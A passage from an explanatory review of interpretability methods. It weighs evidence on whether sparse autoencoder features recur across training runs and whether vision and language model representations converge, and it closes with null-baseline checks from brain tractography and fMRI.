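There is some evidence that SAEs learn similar dictionaries even when trained on different models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in another model's SAE whose activity on the same text was most correlated with it. They then measured how similarly the paired latents' directions were arranged in the two models. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and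 9 billion parameters, one similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A second score, based on the distances between latents, was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

These baselines are so low that the agreement can't be chance. But stretching the space doesn't affect the first score, and the much lower second score suggests that the distances agree only loosely. Lan and colleagues had discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top words in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs, so the result applies only to a favourable selection from each dictionary. They conclude that a notable fraction of latents is specific to each SAE.

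### Same data, different seed

An easier test is to train an SAE twice on the same network. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to changing the random seed. Paulo and Belrose got a very different result with larger dictionaries and TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

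Paulo and Belrose matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

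The null baseline for this test is close to zero. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries before matching them, and no latent had a match above 0.7. So SAEs do find some recurring features, but with only 30 per cent matching, they are far from recovering a single true list.

Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Failing to find a concept in one SAE therefore doesn't show that the network lacks it.

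Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each latent of one SAE in the other 95, again with a cut-off of 0.7 but comparing only decoder directions. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly all of the other runs or almost none, and the type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, "stable" latents recur in at least 95 per cent of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5 per cent. JumpReLU is a type of SAE that learns a minimum strength for each latent.

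| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The oldest autoencoder design is the most reproducible, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Allowing more latents to be active at once improves reconstruction but reduces stability. Lim and colleagues found an extreme case in Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. About 64 per cent of latents were stable across three seeds when up to 64 could be active at once, but only 3 per cent were stable when the limit was 256.

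The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger, the share of stable features fell from 68 to 51 per cent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B but rose from 34 to 39 per cent in one layer of GPT-2.

Longer training makes an SAE's features more stable, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already near its final quality at 5 million. In Gerasimov's main setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

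Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on more and more data end up with the same latents. One condition is that all the dictionaries with the lowest possible loss are identical apart from the order of their latents. If several different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, SAEs can learn different ones no matter how much data they are trained on.

### Two pairs of axes for one plane

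Two runs can learn different features that describe the same plane. Suppose part of what a network represents lies in a plane, and one run describes it with axes pointing east and north, while another uses north-east and north-west. For a point 1 kilometre east and 3 kilometres north of the origin, the first run gives strengths of 1 and 3, and the second gives 2.83 and 1.41. Both pairs reconstruct the same point. Their sums, 4 and 4.24, are also close, so the sparsity penalty is nearly the same for both descriptions.

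In this example, the nearest axes are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, so they would just pass as a match. The disagreement can be greater in more dimensions. The earlier example of superposition used two sets of four perpendicular axes for the same four-dimensional space, one containing (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other (½, ½, ½, ½). No direction in one set has a cosine above ½ with any direction in the other, so a matching test would find no shared features between two such dictionaries.

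Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in GPT-2. They took the unstable latents of one run and found the *r*-dimensional subspace that captured as much as possible of the latents' decoder directions. They then projected the decoder directions of another run's unstable latents onto this subspace and calculated the share of variance explained, which is the average squared length of the projections because every decoder direction has length 1. The subspace explained the other run's latents almost as well as a subspace fitted to those latents directly. The researchers concluded that unstable latents often mix the same underlying directions differently in each run.

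However, by the group's measure, the unstable latents effectively occupy about 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The baseline for this test is therefore high, because even a random subspace of 480 dimensions would explain 62.5 per cent of the variance of randomly chosen directions. All latents may also tend to align with the directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most, which would increase the overlap further.

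The group also trained a linear classifier to identify the unstable latents of one run from their directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. The unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region.

The group also showed that the mechanism works in artificial data. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. A typical latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance. This makes the explanation plausible for language models but doesn't prove that it accounts for all their unstable latents.

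If runs fill the same regions with different latents, some matches might be accidental. Lim and colleagues found that the latents most likely to recur had many close neighbours in their own dictionary, and in such a crowded region a latent could easily land near an unrelated one from another run. But matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Most matches therefore seem genuine, and the shared subspaces are a better explanation for the failed matches than for the successful ones.

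Unstable latents also have less effect on the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from GPT-2 did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. According to automatic descriptions, unstable latents often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles.

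Anyone who wants to edit a network needs to know whether matched latents do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from an image network, separately removed its match from another SAE run, and compared the changes in the network's output. The two latents counted as equivalent if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so chance doesn't explain the successes, but a researcher can't assume that an edit will carry over to another SAE.

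### Clear explanations from random networks

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to interpret, so researchers often have a language model do it. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge new passages, for example by deciding whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. The latent's *interpretability score* measures how accurate these judgements are.

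*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested what a high automated interpretability score means by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

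The control suggests why the random networks scored so well. Even an untrained network gives each word a fixed vector, and its random layers can preserve much of the difference between words, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one latent responded to "papers", and the explanation correctly named the word. Such an explanation rightly scores high, but the latent reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned.

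The interpretability score therefore shows whether an explanation predicts when a latent is active. A high score isn't evidence that the latent is part of a learned computation, because the null baseline is nearly as high as the score for a trained network. The result also doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are meaningless, since similar scores can hide large differences in what the latents represent. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks, and they cite two earlier studies that did find a difference, one of one-layer language models and one of networks trained on chess.

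In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's knowledge. The mildest restriction is a generous baseline, though, because it lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions.

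### Measures that tell trained from random

Heap and colleagues found one measure that does separate trained networks from random ones, which is how widely a latent's activity is spread over different words. The spread stayed low in random networks but increased from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations.

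Repeating the training with new seeds also works. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, while many latents still got high interpretability scores. It isn't obvious why latents for single words should fail to recur. Perhaps each run learned latents for different words, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents.

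This gives stability some value as a test, and defenders of SAEs have argued for using it routinely. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) respond to the pessimistic results by arguing that consistency depends on design choices. With suitable choices, they report an average match of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on a language model, where 1 is perfect. But that average could still include many poor matches. For example, three-quarters of the latents could match at 0.98 and the rest at only 0.26.

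Features that an SAE finds in every run aren't necessarily the true ones either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the features, while JumpReLU and two other types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But in Gerasimov's experiments on GPT-2, JumpReLU latents were more stable than TopK latents at similar sparsity. The two setups are too different to compare directly, but a method could plausibly make the same mistake in every run.

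Many researchers now make a more modest claim for SAEs. Leask and colleagues say SAEs may still be useful tools, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends presenting their latents as "one valid approximate decomposition". Such a decomposition is enough for many purposes. For example, a latent that reliably detects medical text is useful even if another run divides medical text differently. But it can't support a safety argument that depends on having found every feature.

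Some groups are trying to make the dictionaries more reproducible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) optimises the sparse code separately for each input. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But during that training some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

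## Do the representations of different models converge as the models grow?

Two sparse autoencoders can find different features simply because they divide the same space along different axes. Comparing whole representations avoids this problem, and it works even between networks that have different units and layers or take different kinds of input. The boldest claim about whole representations is that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text are coming to represent the world in the same way.

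### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent the world that produced them.

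Huh and colleagues count two models as aligned if they represent the same things as similar. If a language model places "apple" near "orange", an aligned image model places a picture of an apple near a picture of an orange. Only the similarities between items count, so the models' activation vectors can be completely different and even have different numbers of dimensions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training seems to favour simple solutions. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. The argument covers networks that learn to distinguish pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity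 such a network assigns to two things depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. In the idealised world, pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on descriptions.

Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", whose meaning is hard to show in a picture, and accept that models cannot converge fully if their data contain different information.

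### Counting shared neighbours

The main test used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture-caption pair, the researchers listed the ten pairs with the nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten with the nearest captions according to the language model. The pair's score is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by ten, so three shared neighbours give 0.3. The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* (mKNN) is the average over all pairs, where *k* is the length of each list. With *n* pairs, two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which here is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

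Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest alignment score between a language model and a vision model trained without text was about 0.16, so more than eight in ten neighbours differed. They left open whether this score reflected strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

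The result also depended on how they took the measurements. They averaged the language model's activation vectors over the whole caption, because the vector for the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. This is reasonable when nobody knows which layers should match, but it later caused problems.

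The other common measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the two models' tables of pairwise similarities. Each entry is the dot product of two items' activation vectors, shifted so that every row and column of the table averages zero. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ*K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ*K*<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ*L*<sub>ij</sub>²),

where each sum runs over all the entries. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale.

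The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that two models each place six things along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with *k* = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only 0.25, because cats are closer to cars in one model and closer to apples in the other.

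Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They preferred mKNN partly because it doesn't measure how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is a sensible reason, but it means their main evidence concerns only part of the similarity structure that, according to the hypothesis, models share.

### How unrelated networks come to look alike

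Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width, the number of entries in an activation vector.

Suppose two unrelated networks each give every one of *n* inputs a vector of *d* independent random numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1. The entry that compares an input with itself is a sum of *d* squares, so it is about *d* in both tables. Entries for two different inputs are as often negative as positive, and their squares average *d*. When CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, the products for different inputs roughly cancel out, but the *n* entries on the diagonal contribute about *d*² each. Each table's own sum of squares is about *nd*² from the diagonal plus *n*²*d* from everything else. So

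CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 768 units and 1,024 inputs, two networks that have nothing in common score about 0.43. The table shows how this changes with width.

| Width of both networks | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of mKNN, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the chance level that depends on the effective number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and 50 effective dimensions in both networks, it is about 0.05. Still, better models tend to be wider, so CKA could rise with quality even if the representations were not converging.

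The second problem is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues confirmed that depth has this effect using purely random "layers", where the highest CKA was larger for 128 layers than for two.

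### Shuffling the captions

Their remedy is to measure the null baseline for each pair of models. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Each shuffle applies the same new order to every layer. With 200 shuffles, they combine the 200 scores with the real one, sort all 201 from lowest to highest, and take the 191st as the threshold. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5 per cent of the time. If *s* is the real score and *τ* the threshold, then

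calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09, while an mKNN of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.012 only drops to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia test with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' quality ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. Other measures that use all the distances behaved like CKA, and other neighbour-based measures behaved like mKNN. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seem to match in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

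The group therefore proposed an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, in which models converge only on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which is fair, since models that agreed on every similarity would also agree on neighbours. But it is a considerably weaker claim, because the two models in the six-item example satisfy it perfectly and still arrange the items differently.

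### Did the calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the calibration can hide a real trend. Suppose the best pair of layers in a small model scores 0.30, and the highest chance level of any pair is 0.10. The threshold is then near 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of about 0.22. In a larger model, the best pair scores 0.40, but a different pair has a chance level of 0.35. The calibrated score falls to about 0.08, even though the best match has improved.

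They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA models appear to become less like vision models as they grow, while Pythia models appear to become more like them. This is more plausibly a side effect of the method than a real difference, although the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures rest on only three model sizes each. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. But their explanation is incomplete, because calibrating every pair of layers separately before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend,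 contrary to their prediction.

The shuffling test shows that raw CKA scores cannot be compared across models of different widths, but it doesn't show whether the overall arrangement of the representations converges.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

The neighbour-based evidence held up after calibration, but it came from a small collection of pictures. In a set of 1,024, both models may match a photograph of a car to the same other vehicle simply because nothing is closer. With millions of pictures, their nearest matches may differ, because the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make.

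Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the pool of items. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Many of the remaining matches in the larger pools were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Pairs of models of the same kind scored much higher in the larger pools, between 0.35 and 0.62, but one of those pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which are likely to be more alike than unrelated models are.

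The score stayed stable when *k* grew with the pool so that each list always contained the nearest 1 per cent of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest pool. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. They point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so what Gröger's group called "local" agreement was already coarse.

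The fall to 0.008 is less severe than it looks because the overlap expected by chance fell too. With 15 million items, chance gives less than one in a million, so the models still agree about 12,000 times more often than unrelated models would, compared with about 14 times in the small pool. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and an overlap of 1 per cent is far below that. Both points are correct, and together they show that the models are related but do not share one representation.

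Shi and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the drop. With *k* fixed at 10, a larger pool brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Similarly, two people's rough maps of a country might agree on which ten towns are nearest to a church but not on which ten houses are. Koepke's group had already described this effect in words, so the theorem is less of a rebuttal than it may appear.

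More usefully, their experiment measures how quickly agreement falls for different kinds of pairs as the dataset grows. They enlarged a set of captioned photographs 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384, with *k* fixed at 10. The last column below is calculated from the typical rate of decline they measured.

| Pair of models | Change in mKNN per 1% growth of the pool | Share of mKNN left after 64-fold growth |
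|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different seeds | −0.01% | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21% | 42% |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57% | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00% | 2% |

Agreement between different vision models also falls by more than half, so the difference between images and text can't be the only reason models disagree about details.

Missing detail in captions does not fully explain why a language model and a vision model align less well than two vision models do. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improve alignment, and Koepke and colleagues confirmed this on another set of photographs, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even with captions that long, the rank correlation between the language model's distances and the vision model's was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision models. CKA, which depends more on the few directions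 in which the activations vary most, was 83 to 92 per cent of its value for two vision models.

They also found that within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the rank correlation was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models. That is higher than the figure for all the photographs together and about the same as the figure for category averages. The models evidently share some detail, which does not fit a simple split between coarse agreement and fine disagreement. They may differ more in how they combine categories and details than in the details themselves.

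### Links without distances

Gröger's comparison also changed two things at once. mKNN considers only close neighbours and ignores exact distances, while CKA considers all pairs and uses their numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Junwon You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two changes by adding a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

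After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size. You's group concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. Under a fairly strict rule, less than 6 per cent of the original score remained, both for neighbours and for tree links. But by their formula, a link loses more than 99 per cent of its credit when its lengths differ by just 5 per cent, so hardly any two networks could pass such a test. The advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter. This is more informative, because the advantage should have lasted if larger models were converging on the same distances.

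Calling the shared structure "global" overstates it, because most of it consists of links between nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The other links still matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, so there is some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours. But there was no clear evidence that these links matched better in larger models, which makes the claim that this structure converges with size weak.

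The models differ in which things they place further apart, not only in the scale of their distances. If they ordered the distances the same way, some rising curve would turn one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues tested this and found that allowing any such curve improved the fit over a straight line by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### The case for a small common core

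Models agree on some things and not on others, and the part they share might be simple. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each thing has a few attributes, such as being furry or being food, and that every good model encodes these attributes as directions. Models differ in how strongly they weight each attribute and in how their directions overlap. This would explain the pattern that Gröger's group found, because two things with many attributes in common would be neighbours in every model, while the longer distances could vary.

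To test it, they trained sparse autoencoders on many models and compared the sparse codes instead of the original activations. The codes often, but not always, agreed better across pictures and text. The models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if part of the disagreement came from seeing too few examples. The first result is encouraging, but a sparse autoencoder may improve agreement by discarding information on which the models differ. The result also doesn't show that the attributes are the same in different models.

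Koepke and colleagues found something similar by keeping only the main directions in which the activations vary. Agreement between a vision model and a language model peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions were not noise.

*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) makes the stronger claim that 14 vision networks share the same 16 main directions, with most of the shared structure in only three or four. The headline score of 0.68, compared with 0.19 for random directions, measures how well the main directions in the combined activations of five networks match across kinds of image, such as photographs and medical scans. It therefore provides little evidence about whether separate networks agree. After calibration, the two networks trained to fill in missing parts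 of pictures differed clearly from the other twelve, so the shared structure isn't common to all 14. Radwan also found that it did not extend from vision to audio.

A larger study gives a better idea of how much vision models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models by reducing each model's similarities between 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions. They scored how closely each dimension recurred in the other models, on a scale where zero is the level expected from shuffled data. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical score of 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single model. The dimensions that recurred most usually stood for recognisable kinds of object, such as animals or food. People found no common theme in 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least.

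This supports the idea that different models share some dimensions, but the dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of its similarity structure as the shared ones did.

### Translating without a dictionary

Text models provide the most striking evidence of agreement. An *embedding* is a vector that a model produces to represent a whole text, and two models' embeddings of the same text normally look unrelated. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings share enough structure for the method to infer how they correspond.

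In two of the reported tests, the converted embedding was closest to the correct text's embedding 99 and 95 per cent of the time. These rates are stronger evidence than the average cosine similarities between the converted and correct embeddings, which were 0.80 and 0.87. A standard method for matching two clouds of points reached similarities of 0.70 and 0.85 in the same tests but almost never identified the right text.

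The result shows that one text model's arrangement of representations can be turned into another's, which is possible even if the original distances differ. It also covers only models that learn from text. According to Koepke and colleagues, researchers have matched pictures to words without paired examples only in restricted settings, such as with 100 object categories. This is roughly what we would expect if image and text models share categories but not details.

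### Do larger models agree more?

The hypothesis also says that models' representations become more similar as the models improve. They did in the original test, and the trend remained after calibration for the mutual k-nearest-neighbour measure (mKNN). But Koepke and colleagues found that when they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours in a pool of a million, better language models were hardly any closer to the vision model than worse ones. The trend returned when they used the nearest 1 per cent instead.

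They also repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer. A line fitted to the older models, relating their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests to their alignment with vision, does not fit the newer ones. The newer models' alignment levels off, and their average predicts it better than the line does. The line worked somewhat better for tests closer to plain text prediction. These comparisons kept the vision models fixed, so alignment might still rise further with a better vision model. For text and audio, the group found no trend, perhaps because the audio captions were so short.

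The trend can also depend on whether extreme activation values are capped before distances are measured. Huh's group capped them because a few very large values can dominate the distances. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and mKNN changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Capping may well be the better choice, but the reversal makes the trend less robust than its survival under calibration suggests.

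Mahner and colleagues found that neither size, performance, architecture, training objective nor training data explained how many shared dimensions a vision model had. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale drives convergence, although they studied one layer near the output and used a different measure from mKNN.

### Agreement about what?

No similarity score can establish the hypothesis's claim that models converge on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* makes this point using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs whenever there is a horse, and also when there is a cow on a dark night, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents "horses" or "horses or cows in the dark". Two networks could share this state and agree perfectly while both mistake a cow for a horse.

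*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that models of different kinds share a structure of similarities but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. One of its objections is that the probabilities of events are not themselves a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. This seems answerable, because in the idealised argument representations converge to something definite, a table of how often things occur together. A more practical worry is that models trained on photographs and captions from the internet could agree because the same people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Huh and colleagues themselves raise a related concern, that researchers may be steering models towards human-like representations.

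Vision and language models trained separately agree far more often than chance on which broad kinds of things belong together. In the standard test, this agreement has risen as language models have improved, at least up to the models of 2024. Models of the same kind agree on much more, and some text models agree closely enough that one model's representations can be translated into another's without paired examples. Vision and language models have not converged on which items in a large collection are closest to each other, or on the distances between items. It is still unclear whether their overall arrangement is slowly converging. The stronger claim that all good models arrive at one representation has little support outside the idealised setting in which it was derived.

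## What checks do brain imaging and interpretability now ask for?

Gröger's group shuffled captions to measure the similarity score two unrelated models would get. Most other checks in brain imaging and interpretability work similarly. Researchers apply a method to something whose true structure they already know, such as a simulated brain, a dead fish or a network with random weights, and examine the results.

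### A simulated brain with 25 bundles

The dispute between Wedeen and Catani was hard to settle partly because nobody had a human brain whose wiring was already known. Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, made one on a computer. They reconstructed the fibres in a high-quality scan of one person, and a radiologist picked out 25 major bundles, which filled 71 per cent of the white matter. They then simulated a hospital scan of a brain containing only these bundles, including noise, distortion and head movements. Twenty research groups submitted 96 reconstructions based on this scan. Catani and Tax both took part in the study.

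On average, a submission contained at least part of 21 of the 25 bundles, along with 88 bundles that did not exist. Of the 64 bundles that appeared in most submissions, 41 were false, so agreement between research groups is weak evidence that a pathway is real.

Better scans would not solve the problem, since it persisted even when Maier-Hein and colleagues gave two tracing programs the true fibre directions, without noise, at resolutions down to half a millimetre.

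| Result | 96 submissions | Tracing from the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true bundles' volume covered | 36% | 76% |
| Share of paths connecting the right regions | 54% | 71–82% |
| False bundles | 88 | 102 |

The programs covered much more of the true bundles but drew just as many false ones. The false ones arise because several bundles often pass through the same narrow passage. In the left temporal lobe of the simulated brain, six bundles run almost parallel for a stretch and then separate. The directions alone don't show which fibre entering the passage continues as which fibre leaving it. There are 36 ways to join one of six entrances to one of six exits, and only six are right. Real brains have the same problem. *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* reports that most white matter contains several overlapping bundles, and that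 a single direction within a voxel often belongs to more than one of them.

The contest can reveal false pathways, but Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that its numbers don't carry over directly to real brains. They also used tractography to build the simulated brain, which may favour similar methods. Some of the false bundles resembled pathways described in real brains but left out of the simulation, so a reconstruction that agrees with the anatomy books can still include bundles that aren't there.

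The contest scored connections between regions, not crossing angles or surfaces, so it did not test the brain grid claim. Testing that claim would require applying Wedeen's method to a simulated brain that contains no sheets. Tax's simulated fibres were a small-scale version of this test.

Tracers allow a similar test on real tissue. *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes the IronTract challenge, in which teams received scans of macaque brains that had been injected with tracers. The teams adjusted their software to match the fibres from one injection site, then applied it unchanged to another. This can reveal when software works only on the example used to tune it. The programs often failed where fibres branched, fanned out or turned. Fanning was one of Catani's complaints in 2012, and it remains a problem even though crossings have become easier to resolve.

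### A dead salmon and three million mock experiments

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. A typical analysis runs a separate statistical test on each of tens of thousands of voxels, so some will appear active by chance. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and asking it to judge their emotions.

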